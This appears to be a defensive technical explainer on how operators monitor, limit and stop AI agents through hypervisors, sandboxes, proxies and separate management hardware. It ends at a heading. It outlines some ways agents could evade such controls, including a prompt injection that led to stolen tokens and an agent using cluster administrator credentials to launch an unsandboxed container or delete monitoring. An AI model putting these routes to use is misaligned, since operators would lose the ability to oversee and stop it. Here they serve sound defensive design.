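# Monitoring and limiting deployed AI systems from a management layer they cannot reach

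## What a management layer is and what an operator controls through it

A management layer is the software, hardware and people with authority over a running computer system, placed where that system has no permitted way to read or change them. The idea comes from the large computers of the 1960s and 1970s, on which several users ran programs at once. The owner needed a layer beneath those programs to divide up the memory, keep users out of each other's data and take back control of the machine when necessary. Cloud companies rent out servers on the same principle today.

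The same arrangement can work for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools in a loop, so the model's output leads to actions on a computer. The operator is the organisation that runs the AI system and its underlying machines. The workload is everything the operator manages: the model, the program around it, and any code the agent runs.

### One request, from the model to the network

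Suppose a company asks an agent to analyse a spreadsheet, and the agent needs a software package that its machine lacks. The model runs on an inference server, a machine (usually with graphics processors) that holds the model's weights and computes its output. The output is text, which here includes a command such as `pip install pandas`. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026), an account of how OpenAI gave its models a computer to work on, stresses that a model "only proposes a tool call" and cannot execute it. Whoever runs the inference server can read all of the session's text, including the command, and can withhold the command before it runs.

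The text then goes to the agent's program, or harness, which *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) defines as the software layer that mediates between the model and its environment. The harness extracts the command from the text, checks it against any rules the operator has set, may ask a person for approval, and forwards it. It receives the whole command and can refuse it. The harness and the model can run on different machines. For example, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the command-line version of the company's coding agent sends a request over the web to OpenAI's servers each time it needs output from the model.

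The command then reaches the tool sandbox, an isolated environment for executing the agent's commands and code. A shell starts the installer, which fetches the other packages that the first one depends on. Many package formats also let the author include a script that runs during installation. The model wrote none of these programs or scripts, but they must all go through an operating-system kernel to open a file or make a connection. If the sandbox is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, that kernel is the guest kernel. It can log each request and refuse it. A request to open a file shows only that a process is opening it, with no information about the spreadsheet that led to the request.

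The guest kernel usually has no network card of its own. It addresses a virtual one, and the hypervisor, the program that creates virtual machines and controls their access to real hardware, arranges the transfer. The hypervisor can inspect memory and packets, drop the packets, or pause or destroy the whole virtual machine. It is also the first checkpoint after the harness that code in the sandbox cannot overrule by taking over the guest kernel, short of exploiting a flaw in the hypervisor itself. (A container, which shares its host's kernel, lacks this barrier.)

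Finally, the operator controls network access. In OpenAI's hosted containers, all outbound requests pass through a proxy with a list of permitted destinations. Xu and colleagues give package installation as one reason to allow network access at all, and the proxy can refuse such a request if the package index is not on the list. The proxy also keeps passwords and access keys out of the container, which holds only placeholders. It substitutes the real secret when a request goes to an approved destination.

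The installer's output returns to the harness, which adds it to the model's next input. In OpenAI's service, the model caps the output of each command, for instance at 1,000 characters, and the service keeps the beginning and end of any longer output and marks the omission. A warning printed halfway through a long installation may therefore not reach the model or anyone who reads only the conversation.

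### The model and the tool sandbox

An operator of agents manages both the model on the inference server and the code that the agent runs in the tool sandbox. These often run on separate machines, and a management layer around one does not automatically have access to the other. For example, when an agent runs an installation script, a monitor on the inference server can read the model's stated purpose and its command but can't observe what the script does. A hypervisor under the sandbox can inspect the script's memory and traffic, but it gets the model's reasoning only if someone supplies it.

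Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to separate the two deliberately. Its *Scaling Managed Agents* recounts that the company first put the harness, the sandbox and the session log in a single container, which also placed credentials alongside untrusted code. An attacker who hid instructions in material Claude was reading (prompt injection) only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment, and could then use the stolen tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions. Engineers could monitor sessions only through a stream of events, in which a bug in the harness, a lost packet and a dead container all looked the same. To tell them apart, someone had to open a shell inside the container, which often held user data.

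To address this, Anthropic moved the harness out of the sandbox. The harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and receiving a string of text. The session log is outside both, and the harness only adds entries to it.

Other designers draw the boundary elsewhere. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes IronClaw, an agent system that runs the tools it calls directly in a confined WebAssembly runtime. Tools it reaches through a separate server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, run outside that runtime. A single unsandboxed helper or unfiltered channel leaves the protection incomplete. NemoClaw mitigates most of these problems by putting the entire agent in a sandbox. However, this places the agent's program in the same sandbox as the code it runs, an arrangement that Anthropic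 gave up. That is tolerable if secrets stay outside the sandbox, as they do behind OpenAI's proxy, but much less so if they don't.

### Privilege levels and traps

The hypervisor's authority over a sandbox depends on how the processor restricts instructions. A conventional processor has at least two modes. Operating-system kernels use supervisor mode, in which all instructions are available, and ordinary programs use user mode, in which some are not. A privileged instruction works normally in supervisor mode but *traps* in user mode, meaning that the processor suspends the program and saves its mode, its position and the limits of its memory. The processor then jumps to a routine that more privileged software installed beforehand, and the program cannot change the destination.

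Virtual machines complicate this because a guest kernel is written to run in supervisor mode, which would give it control of the whole physical machine. The classical solution is to run the guest kernel in user mode. When it attempts a privileged instruction, the processor traps to the hypervisor, which reproduces on the virtual machine what the instruction would have done on a real one, then resumes the guest.

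All of this depends on every dangerous instruction actually trapping. Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg made the condition precise in 1974. They called an instruction *sensitive* if it tries to change the processor's mode or the memory available to a program, or if its result depends on the mode or on where the program sits in real memory. Write S for the set of sensitive instructions and P for the set of privileged ones. For a conventional machine of their period, a hypervisor (they said "virtual machine monitor") is possible if

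S ⊆ P,

that is, if every sensitive instruction is also privileged.

Their proof builds the monitor from three parts: a dispatcher, which runs after each trap; an allocator, which decides what resources to grant; and one interpreting routine for each privileged instruction. Because every sensitive instruction traps, any attempt to change the allocation of memory goes through the allocator. But on the PDP-10, a computer of the time, the instruction for returning to user mode was sensitive and did not trap, so a guest kernel could execute it without the monitor detecting that the virtual machine's mode should have changed.

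The condition is sufficient but not strictly necessary. Processor designers were slow to adopt it. *The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades*, a post from a University of Notre Dame operating-systems course, describes the theorem as the most important result that computer science has persistently ignored. Hypervisors for ordinary PC processors relied on software workarounds until Intel and AMD added hardware support in 2005 and 2006.

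Intel's version adds a second division on top of the old privilege levels. According to Intel's processor manual (2023), the hypervisor runs in "root operation" and guests run in "non-root operation". A guest kernel still runs at level 0, the highest privilege level, as its programmers intended. In non-root operation, however, certain instructions and events cause a *VM exit*, which transfers control to an entry point that the hypervisor has specified. The hypervisor sets many of these triggers in a control structure in memory. A *VM entry* returns control to the guest.

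Memory has a similar two-level arrangement. On the Arm processors that Arm (2019) describes, the guest kernel's tables translate each program's addresses into what the kernel treats as physical addresses, and a second set of tables, controlled by the hypervisor, translates those into actual physical addresses. The virtual machine can access only the memory that the second set maps for it. If the two sets specify different permissions, the more restrictive one normally applies.

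Arm walks through an access to a virtual serial port, and the steps are the same in outline for other emulated devices:

1. A program in the virtual machine tries to read the port.
2. The second translation has no valid entry for that address, so the processor blocks the access and passes control to the hypervisor, along with the address, the size of the access and whether it was a read or a write.
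3. The hypervisor works out which part of the device the program wanted, imitates the result and resumes the guest.

Emulating a real network card in this way is slow, so guests mostly use drivers written for virtual devices. An operator can also assign a physical device directly to a virtual machine, which then uses it without a trap at each access. This is faster, but the hypervisor can no longer observe individual operations on the device.

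### What a hypervisor must guarantee

Popek and Goldberg required three properties of a virtual machine monitor. Equivalence means that a program behaves as it would on the bare machine, except for differences in timing and resource availability. Efficiency means that harmless instructions run directly on the hardware. The third property, resource control, is what makes a hypervisor useful for management.

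To control resources, a monitor must keep programs from reaching any resource it has not explicitly allocated to them, and it must be able, under certain circumstances, to take back resources it has allocated. Without the second ability, the monitor would confine a program but the program would keep whatever it had been given.

Their proof covers only memory. It leaves out input and output devices and does not treat the processor as a resource, a simplification that the two authors acknowledged would not hold in most practical systems. Leaving out the processor matters for AI because computing time is a large part of what an operator wants to ration. A program that loops forever on harmless instructions never traps, so a hypervisor needs an interruption from outside the program, such as one from a hardware timer, to get the processor back.

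*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a standard that an operator can use to judge whether such a mechanism works. The report was for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The usual defence was a barrier around the machine and its users, but Anderson's panel was concerned with a malicious user already inside the barrier, who had legitimate access and could write and run programs. An agent with a shell has the same opportunities, whether or not anyone intended it to misuse them.

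The proposal was a *reference monitor*, a checker that compares every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs with a list of what it may do. One can picture the list as a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a checker that the workload can alter protects nothing.
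- It must run on every reference. If some programs bypass it, they become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for analysis and testing that people can be sure is complete.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell system then in use. Its hardware kept each user's program within its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, which broke the second requirement. Counting the operating system as part of the checker would not have helped, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. Testing by attack could not replace verification either. Teams of hired attackers had succeeded in every known attempt, and Anderson argued that even a failed attack would have left the system's security unknown, since undiscovered flaws might remain.

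By this standard, the approval prompt in an agent's harness is a weak control over code. It checks the command to install a package once, but not the thousands of references the installer then makes. The network proxy is a better control over network traffic, provided the sandbox has no other route out. A hypervisor comes closest to meeting the standard for memory and devices, though the size of its code is a weakness. None of these controls identifies users, physically protects the machines, secures communications or ensures that the hardware works correctly. Anderson left these tasks outside the concept, and an operator has to handle them separately.

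### Observing, recording, limiting and stopping

An operator with this kind of layer can observe the workload because requests pass through points the operator controls. The operator can record these observations in a place the workload cannot write to. The operator can also limit the workload by deciding what to allocate to it, and stop it by taking the allocation back.

In the package example, what an operator can observe ranges from the full command at the harness to only the destination at the proxy. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a session log of every model call, tool call and result, from which an engineer can reconstruct a whole run. Such a log omits anything the installation script did without reporting it, so a full history also needs records from the sandbox. Limits can be plain numbers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that AI providers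 offer, reports that Google's Vertex AI platform sets a quota of 1,000 code-execution requests a minute in each region.

To stop an agent completely, an operator has to cut off the model, shut down the sandbox, and prevent either from restarting. Under Anthropic's design, when a sandbox container fails, the harness reports the failure to Claude as a tool error, and Claude may decide to try again in a new container. When the harness crashes, a new one can read the session log and resume from the last event. Anthropic built these features for reliability, but they also mean that destroying the sandbox interrupts the agent without ending its run. Cutting off the model isn't enough either, because a process already running in the sandbox can continue without it.

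Unlike instructions, these powers don't depend on the model's compliance. An operator can tell a model in its prompt not to install packages, but whether the model complies depends on how it interprets the instruction, what else it reads, and what it is trying to do. If the sandbox has no route to a package index, the model can't download packages from it even if it tries.

Anthropic faced this choice over credentials and chose to make the agent's tokens unreachable from the sandbox. For MCP tools, the tokens sit in a separate vault, and a proxy fetches the right one and makes the outside call on the agent's behalf. Anthropic argued that the obvious mitigation, giving the agent tokens with narrow permissions, assumes limits on what Claude can do with such a token, and that this assumption weakens as models improve.

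This prevents an agent from stealing a token, but the agent can still misuse the access that the token provides. An agent that can push code to a repository can push bad code without ever seeing the token. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* separates two kinds of failure here. A correctly isolated process may still destroy files in its own workspace, which is a failure of permissions inside an intact sandbox. A process that has escaped its sandbox is beyond the control of any approval rule. An operator therefore needs both isolation and approval rules, because strengthening one does not prevent the failures that the other addresses.

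### Who the operator is

The operator may be several organizations. The company that developed the model may run the inference server, a cloud provider may own the physical machines and the hypervisor, and a business customer may choose the tools and hold the data. Each has the four powers over its own part of the system.

The division of responsibility between customer and provider varies by product. *Beyond Training* reports that customers must supply the sandbox for Amazon's Bedrock service and for the Anthropic tool that lets Claude operate a computer's screen and keyboard. Anthropic provides an example built on a Docker container. OpenAI offers its own sandbox to developers who build agents with its software kit. Anthropic says that with Managed Agents, the customer defines the task, the tools and the guardrails, and Anthropic runs the agent.

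When the customer supplies the sandbox, the model's developer receives only the results that the customer's harness sends back, and cannot directly see or kill a process there. The customer can see and kill processes, but cannot inspect the model's internal activity. The cloud provider can halt the virtual machine without knowing what the agent was for. A confidential virtual machine further limits what the provider can see, because the hardware shields the machine's memory even from its host. A developer that runs its own agents on its own machines can fill all three roles at once.

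## How virtualised computing separates a workload from its supervisor

Operators can choose among several architectures for keeping a supervisor out of a workload's reach, which differ mainly in how much the workload and the supervisor share. Containers share an operating-system kernel with their host. Virtual machines run their own kernels but share the processor and memory. Some cloud servers also move networking, storage and management onto separate circuit boards. Sharing less usually means trusting less code, but it can slow the system, use more memory or make the workload harder for the operator to observe.

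During the package installation described earlier, the installer opens a file, and each architecture handles that request differently.

### Containers

A Linux container is a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the machine, which the host kernel enforces. Namespaces give the group its own set of files, process numbers and network interfaces. Control groups (cgroups) limit its memory and processor time. A filter called seccomp restricts its system calls, which are the requests programs make to the kernel. To open a file in a container, the installer calls the host kernel directly, and the kernel finds the file within the container's view and opens it.

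With containers, the host kernel both serves the workload and isolates it. The trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the isolation to hold, therefore includes the whole host kernel and the software that starts the containers. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) treats each of Linux's roughly 350 system calls as a possible route of attack. Docker, a widely used container system, blocks 44 of them by default and allows the rest.

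An operator can block more system calls, but this breaks programs that need them. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu Linux needs 224. AWS's Lambda service runs whatever code its customers upload, so AWS could not know in advance which calls to allow. An operator has the same difficulty with an agent that writes new programs in every session.

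Containers add little overhead because they don't need a second kernel. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports that creating and destroying a container with Docker took 1.014 seconds. A simple system call took 0.29 microseconds inside the container and 0.22 outside.

### A kernel in user space: gVisor

gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the workload and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary process on the host. It reimplements Linux's system calls, memory management, file systems and networking in Go, a memory-safe programming language. When a sandboxed program asks for its own process number, for example, the Sentry answers from a private table and the host kernel never receives the question. According to gVisor, the Sentry passes no system call through to the host. It may make calls of its own to serve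 a request, but the program doesn't choose their arguments.

In the version of gVisor that Young and colleagues tested, the Sentry had no permission to open files on the host. It had to request each file from a helper process, the Gofer, which opened the file and passed back a handle for reading and writing. gVisor's *Security Model* describes a setting, directfs, that lets the Sentry open files itself.

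An attacker trying to escape gVisor would need to take over the Sentry and then find a flaw in the host kernel that can be reached through the few system calls the Sentry is allowed to make. Anjali and colleagues counted 53 such calls, or 68 if the operator lets the sandbox use the host's own networking. The trusted computing base still includes the host kernel, which gVisor relies on to limit resource use and prevent leaks through shared processor hardware.

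The extra kernel can greatly slow system calls and file operations, but it hardly affects pure computation. Young and colleagues found that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, and that opening and closing a file through the Gofer took 216 times as long. Importing Python modules, which an agent doing data analysis does often, was usually two to four times slower, although some imports were faster than in the ordinary container when the files were in the Sentry's internal file system. Code that only computes runs directly on the processor, and gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports no penalty for it.

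These measurements are old and cover two ways of intercepting system calls, one of which used Linux's debugging interface. gVisor now uses a different method, Systrap, by default. An account of running gVisor at the Chinese company Ant reports that interception takes about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for a complete native call (gVisor, 2021). The 216-fold figure in particular may be a poor guide to a current installation with directfs.

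### Virtual machines and microVMs

In a virtual machine, the installer calls a guest kernel, which looks up the file in its own file system. If the contents aren't already in memory, the guest kernel requests blocks by number from its virtual disk. This request triggers a VM exit, which transfers control to the hypervisor. On Linux hosts the hypervisor is usually KVM, which is part of the host kernel. KVM passes the request to an ordinary host program that emulates the disk, and that program reads the blocks and returns them. The host needs only the block numbers to do this, not any information about the file.

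The processor, KVM and the emulator enforce the boundary together. The operator assumes that the guest kernel may be hostile, so the workload can use every feature of that kernel. From inside, the workload can address the virtual devices and the memory the hypervisor has mapped for it.

QEMU is the traditional emulating program. Agache and colleagues count more than 1.4 million lines of code in it and 120,000 in KVM. QEMU imitates over 40 devices, including USB, video and sound hardware that most server workloads never use. AWS wanted virtual machines for Lambda but considered QEMU too large and slow, so it kept KVM and replaced QEMU with Firecracker, which is about 50,000 lines of Rust. Firecracker gives a microVM only a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. It cannot boot Windows without significant changes. The disk code is about 1,400 lines. The designers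 chose to give guests a disk of numbered blocks instead of access to a host file system, which would need much more code.

Firecracker's designers also planned for flaws in Firecracker itself. A program called the jailer confines each Firecracker process before the guest starts. It gives the process an almost empty file system and limits it to 24 system calls, with checks on their arguments, and 30 device-control operations. (Anjali and colleagues counted 36 permitted system calls in a slightly earlier version.) Guest code that took over the emulator would still have to escape this sandbox. But Firecracker relies on the host's Linux kernel for scheduling, memory management and storage, and Agache and colleagues acknowledge that this enlarges the trusted computing base.

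#### What a microVM costs

The paper gives a memory overhead of about 3 MB for each Firecracker microVM, 13 MB for Intel's Cloud Hypervisor and 131 MB for QEMU. The difference matters most for small workloads. Without overhead, a server with 1 TB of memory has room for about 8,000 Lambda functions of 128 MB each. The emulator's overhead alone leaves that number near 8,000 with Firecracker but reduces it to about 4,000 with QEMU.

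Firecracker boots to application code in under 125 milliseconds. In the paper's tests, QEMU with a similarly minimal kernel took about 50 milliseconds longer. The kernel that ships with Ubuntu 18.04 added 900 milliseconds, partly because it waited for old hardware that Firecracker doesn't emulate. An operator who wants virtual machines to boot quickly therefore gains more from trimming the guest kernel than from changing the emulator. These times aren't comparable with the one second for a Docker container, which includes Docker's own setup and cleanup.

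Even 125 milliseconds was too long for some Lambda requests, so AWS keeps a pool of microVMs already running. The average number needed follows from Little's law:

pool size = creation rate × creation time.

If a microVM takes 125 milliseconds to start, each spare can be used and replaced eight times a second, so a service that starts 400 agent sessions a second would need about 50 spares.

Input and output were slower in Firecracker than on bare hardware. Its network connection carried about 15 gigabits a second, compared with 44 on the host, and its disk handled about 13,000 small reads a second on hardware capable of 340,000. These figures are for the 2020 software, and Agache and colleagues expected to improve both.

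AWS reuses a microVM for many calls to the same function, for up to 12 hours, and anything one call leaves in memory is available to the next. The microVM boundary therefore isolates functions from each other, but not successive calls to the same function. Operators of agents similarly have to decide whether a new session gets a new machine or one that still holds what an earlier session left behind.

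#### How much of the host kernel the workload still exercises

Firecracker and gVisor each give a workload its own kernel, yet both used more of the host kernel's code than ordinary Linux processes did in tests by Anjali and colleagues. The researchers ran benchmarks for computing, networking, memory and file writing for ten minutes each on every platform, and recorded which of the host kernel's 806,318 lines of code ran. Ordinary processes used 63,163 lines, Firecracker 77,392, containers 90,595 and gVisor 91,161.

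This undercuts the simple claim that gVisor and microVMs shield a host by keeping its code idle. But the benchmarks were well-behaved programs, so both may still be safer than containers against hostile ones. A hostile program in a container can make hundreds of different calls to the host with arguments of its choosing. In gVisor or Firecracker, it must first take over another program that is allowed to make only a few dozen. Agache and colleagues add that their emulator relies mostly on host code that everyone uses, and they cite research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in such frequently used paths.

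Whether a virtual machine is safer than gVisor is less settled. gVisor's developers argue that using virtualisation hardware does not by itself make a system safer, because the code that emulates devices can be more complex than a system call and often runs without a sandbox. Much of that objection does not apply to Firecracker, which emulates only a few devices and runs inside a sandbox set up by its jailer, but it does apply to a default QEMU installation.

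### Management on separate hardware

In all of these designs the supervisor runs on the same processor as the workload. Traditional hypervisors also depend on a privileged operating system that runs beside the guests and holds the device drivers and management tools. Whoever takes over that system controls every guest on the machine.

*The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System* describes the platform under all the virtual servers that AWS's EC2 rental service has launched since the beginning of 2018. AWS moved the management functions off each server's main processor and onto Nitro cards, which are add-in boards with their own processors. The cards provide networking, handle requests to virtual disks, and control the server as a whole. A small hypervisor remains on the main processor to allocate memory and computing time. A workload that took over the hypervisor would still have to get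 its network traffic and storage requests past the cards.

The cards' physical separation enforces part of the boundary. The trusted computing base consists of the cards, their firmware and the remaining hypervisor. AWS says that moving this work off the main board leaves practically all of the server's computing power and memory for customers. The obvious drawback is the need for special hardware, and customers also have to rely on AWS's own account for much of the security case. AWS (2026) cites a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group to support its claims, but a review of the architecture is weaker evidence than a public examination of the code.

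Lambda combines the two approaches. Its Firecracker microVMs run on EC2 machines that AWS provides without a hypervisor, so each function runs inside Firecracker's boundary, on top of the Nitro hardware.

Other operators can buy comparable parts, such as a data processing unit (DPU), which is a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system. A DPU can run a firewall or encrypt storage under rules that the host's kernel cannot control, provided the operator configures it that way. It can monitor only the traffic that passes through it, so it misses traffic between two processes on the host, and it cannot read the contents of encrypted connections.

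A baseboard management controller is an older and more common device, a small computer on a server's motherboard that keeps running when the server is switched off. An administrator can use it to cut the power, watch the console or install a new operating system from another building, so it is useful for stopping a machine whose software no longer responds. However, many motherboards also let the host's administrator account send commands to the controller, including commands to create new users. An operator who relies on the controller to stop a workload needs to disable that path or ensure that the workload can't gain administrator access to the host.

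### The management network and administrator credentials

Operators usually put these controllers on a management network, along with the hypervisors' control programs and the servers that coordinate them. This network may have its own cables and switches, or share them with ordinary traffic under rules that keep the two apart. The workload's network card has no route to the management network, so a program in the sandbox can't send commands to the controllers. Administrators can still reach a machine through it after cutting off the machine's ordinary traffic.

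AWS restricts this network further. Its *Passive communications design* explains that Nitro components never open outbound connections in normal operation. One hardened service listens for commands, checks their parameters and returns results. AWS gives its staff only a limited set of commands, none of which can read customers' data, and there is no equivalent of the all-powerful "root" account.

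None of this helps if the operator gives the workload a valid administrator's password or key. Suppose an agent runs in a microVM within a cluster, a group of machines that an orchestrator such as Kubernetes manages as one, and the microVM holds administrator credentials for that cluster:

1. The agent sends the orchestrator an ordinary request to start a new container, with the host's file system attached and no gVisor or virtual machine around it.
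2. The orchestrator checks the credentials and finds that an administrator may do this.
3. Software on one of the hosts, which has authority over that host, starts the container.
4. The agent's code now runs with access to the host's files. It could equally have asked the orchestrator to delete the monitoring programs or change the network rules.

The microVM's isolation did not fail. In Anderson's terms, the reference monitor checked its table of permissions and correctly found that the agent was allowed to make the request. gVisor's documentation states that a sandbox in general "is not a substitute for a secure architecture", since an attacker doesn't need to escape if a service it can reach will do what it wants.

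The same applies to a customer's account with a cloud provider. AWS's restrictions on its own staff don't stop an agent with the customer's administrator key from deleting the customer's servers or opening their firewalls.

An operator can keep a report-writing agent from controlling its supervisor by withholding the credentials for the management layer. This is harder when the agent's job is to run the infrastructure, because some of the permissions it needs also give it control over its supervisor. The operator then has to put the agent's sandbox, logs and network rules under a different account, in a cluster that the agent doesn't administer.

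### Confidential virtual machines

The architectures described so far protect the host from the guest. Confidential virtual machines also protect the guest from the host, for customers who don't want to trust it.

The hypervisor and the software around it are large enough to contain many vulnerabilities. Mi, Li and colleagues, in *(Mostly) Exitless VM Protection from Untrusted Hypervisor through Disaggregated Nested Virtualization*, count 303 discovered in the Xen hypervisor from 2012 to 2019. An attacker who controls the hypervisor can read every guest. Researchers first tried to solve this in software. CloudVisor placed a tiny second hypervisor beneath Xen to block it from reading its guests' memory, but every exchange between a guest and Xen then had to pass through the lower layer, which added up to 54.5% overhead on workloads with heavy input and output. Mi and colleagues moved most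 of the checks into a small guardian beside each guest, and report negligible overhead on most benchmarks. They present the design as a reference monitor that is tamper-proof and intercepts every exchange, and leave the remaining requirement, verification, to future work.

Processor makers have since built the protection into hardware:

- AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor can't obtain. A table that the processor checks records which machine owns each page of memory, so the hypervisor can't overwrite or swap a guest's private pages.
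- Intel's TDX places a signed software module between the hypervisor and the protected guests. The module runs in a special processor mode and controls the guests' private memory mappings.
- Arm's CCA gives that job to a small monitor program, while the hardware keeps the host out of memory that belongs to a protected guest.

The guest's trusted computing base shrinks to the processor, its security firmware and the guest's own software. A customer can check the guest before sending it secrets by using attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware of what was loaded. The guest must exchange data with the outside world through memory pages it leaves open to the host. Copying data in and out of those pages slows input and output, by an amount that depends heavily on the workload.

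AWS uses "confidential computing" in a different sense, to mean attestation combined with Nitro's lack of any mechanism for AWS staff to access customers' machines. That protection comes from the design of AWS's own system, which the customer still has to trust.

A confidential virtual machine encrypts the guest's memory, which can protect a model's weights from the company that owns the servers but also prevents a monitor on the host from reading that memory. The operator can then observe the workload mainly through software placed in the guest or at the network. If the workload took over the guest kernel, the encryption would hide its activity from the operator too. The host can still deny the guest processor time, cut its network connection or shut it down.

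### GPUs

Graphics processors (GPUs) weaken several of these boundaries because emulating a GPU in software would be far too slow. An operator who needs full speed assigns the physical GPU to one virtual machine (passthrough), and the guest's driver then writes commands directly to the GPU. A hardware unit, the IOMMU, checks the GPU's memory accesses so that the GPU can't read another guest's memory or the host's.

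The hypervisor can't observe or refuse individual commands sent to a directly assigned device such as a GPU, so it can't use them to tell whether the guest is running a model or training a new one. It still decides which GPU the guest gets and which memory the GPU may use. The GPU's firmware becomes part of the trusted computing base, and the operator must clear the GPU's memory before another guest uses it. Where fast links connect several GPUs directly, data can move between them without crossing the virtual network card.

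Partitioning lets several guests share one GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a supported chip into as many as seven parts, each with its own memory and computing units. In another method, driver software on the host gives guests turns on the same units. In both cases the separation between guests depends on the GPU and its maker's software, and the hypervisor can do little to check that separation.

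MicroVMs originally avoided the problem by leaving GPUs out. Firecracker's engineers removed the GPU driver from the code they started with. Agache and colleagues wrote in 2020 that passthrough would be faster than their virtual devices, but that hardware could not yet support it for thousands of short-lived virtual machines.

This matters less for a typical agent. The operator's own program writes the GPU commands on the inference server, and the tool sandbox usually needs no GPU, so it can run in a microVM. But an agent that does machine-learning research writes GPU programs itself and needs the hardware to run them, so its sandbox loses the close mediation that makes microVMs attractive.

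### Products called agent hypervisors

Some software for managing agents uses the word "hypervisor" for something different. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor*, in public preview in 2026, is a Python package that developers install with `pip` and either import into an application or run as a separate web service.

The package's documentation compares its four "execution rings" to the privilege levels of a processor, but the rings are categories in a program. Unknown agents start in ring 3 with read-only access. An agent with a trust score above 0.60 enters ring 2 and may take reversible actions. Ring 1, which allows irreversible actions, requires a score above 0.95 and a consensus. The package also limits request rates, undoes failed sequences of steps and keeps a tamper-evident record. Its kill switch is a function that the application calls.

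In Microsoft's introductory example, the application gives the package a Python function for drafting an email, and the package runs it. The documentation mentions no virtual machine, separate kernel or hardware protection between the two. Code in a Python process can generally alter other objects in that process, including those that hold trust scores, so an agent that can run arbitrary Python there could tamper with its supervisor. Microsoft also shows a setup in which the service runs in its own container. If the agent runs elsewhere, the container rather than the package provides a real boundary, and the service's rules apply only to actions that the application routes through it.

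Such a package can still be useful because it works with agents, tasks and permissions, which a hypervisor doesn't recognise. Microsoft measured a complete cycle of the package's checks at 268 microseconds. Like the approval rules in an agent's harness, the package needs one of the other architectures around the agent for enforcement.

### Comparison and current practice

The costs in the table date from the year shown, and the tests behind them differ, so they indicate rough size only.

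| Architecture | What enforces the boundary | What the workload can address | Trusted computing base | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Host kernel | Most of the host's system calls | Whole host kernel, container software | 1.01 s to create and destroy (2019) |
| gVisor | Sentry, then the host kernel's filters | The Sentry's version of Linux | Sentry, Gofer, host kernel | 1.12–1.18 s to create and destroy; file opens up to 216 times slower (2019) |
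| Full virtual machine (KVM and QEMU) | Processor, KVM, QEMU | Guest kernel, up to 40 or more virtual devices | KVM (120,000 lines), QEMU (1.4 million), host kernel | 131 MB each (2020) |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Processor, KVM, Firecracker, jailer | Guest kernel, four kinds of virtual device | KVM, Firecracker (50,000 lines), host kernel | 3 MB each; boots in under 125 ms (2020) |
| AWS Nitro | Processor, small hypervisor, separate cards | Guest kernel, devices that the cards provide | Hypervisor, cards, firmware | Special hardware; close to bare-metal speed, by AWS's account |
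| Confidential virtual machine | As for a virtual machine, plus memory protection against the host | As for a virtual machine | For the guest's secrets: processor, security firmware, guest software | Slower input and output, depending on workload |

Researchers have found flaws in each of these kinds of boundary, and *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares the vulnerability histories of several sandbox engines.

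Companies that run agent code for others have largely adopted microVMs. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, names E2B and Vercel Sandbox as commercial services built on Firecracker. These services, like Lambda, run unknown programs from many customers on shared machines. *Tracekit Box* (2026), another sandbox design, uses Firecracker on the grounds that it is the strongest isolation that starts quickly enough to give every job its own virtual machine. The paper also lists microsandbox, a tool that operators use to run microVMs on their own servers.

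Weaker boundaries are common on developers' own computers. *SideKernel* reports that many coding-agent sandboxes on the market share a kernel with the host. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, for example, confines a local agent with the operating system's own restrictions and sends its network traffic through a proxy that filters by domain. *SideKernel* rates containers as weaker than microVMs but leaves open how the sandbox built into macOS compares, since that depends on the assumed attacker.

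The lighter approach can save startup time. *Sandlock* (2026), a tool that confines agent code with features of the ordinary Linux kernel, is aimed at tasks as short as a single 50-millisecond run of Python. Booting a microVM takes 125 milliseconds, which would more than triple the time such a task takes. *Sandlock* aims to start in under 10 milliseconds without administrator rights, and to let a user preview file changes before keeping them. The time saved matters when an agent makes thousands of tiny calls and each needs its own sandbox. It matters much less if the agent keeps one microVM for a whole session, because the microVM boots only once and the session may last minutes.

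The choice also depends on what the operator expects from the agent. A shared kernel may be enough to stop an agent from deleting the wrong directory by mistake, but it is a poor defence against code that probes the kernel for flaws, whether that code came from a malicious package or from the model. Designs such as Guillotine and *Airlock* (2026) assume hostile code of this kind.

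## Watching the workload's memory, system calls and traffic from outside

Security monitors traditionally ran either on the machine they protected or on the network. A monitor on the machine can examine its programs in detail, but an intruder who takes over the machine can disable the monitor. Network monitors are harder to attack but can examine only traffic. Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2003), in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, moved the monitor out of the virtual machine and connected it to the hypervisor. The monitor can then read the virtual machine's memory and processor state to work out what the software inside is doing, a technique they named virtual machine introspection.

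The technique uses abilities that a hypervisor already has. The hypervisor isolates the monitor from the guest, can read all of the guest's memory, registers and device state, and can interrupt the guest when certain events occur. If the monitor crashes, the hypervisor can also suspend the guest until the monitor restarts, whereas a crashed network monitor usually lets traffic through unobserved.

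### Rebuilding a list of processes

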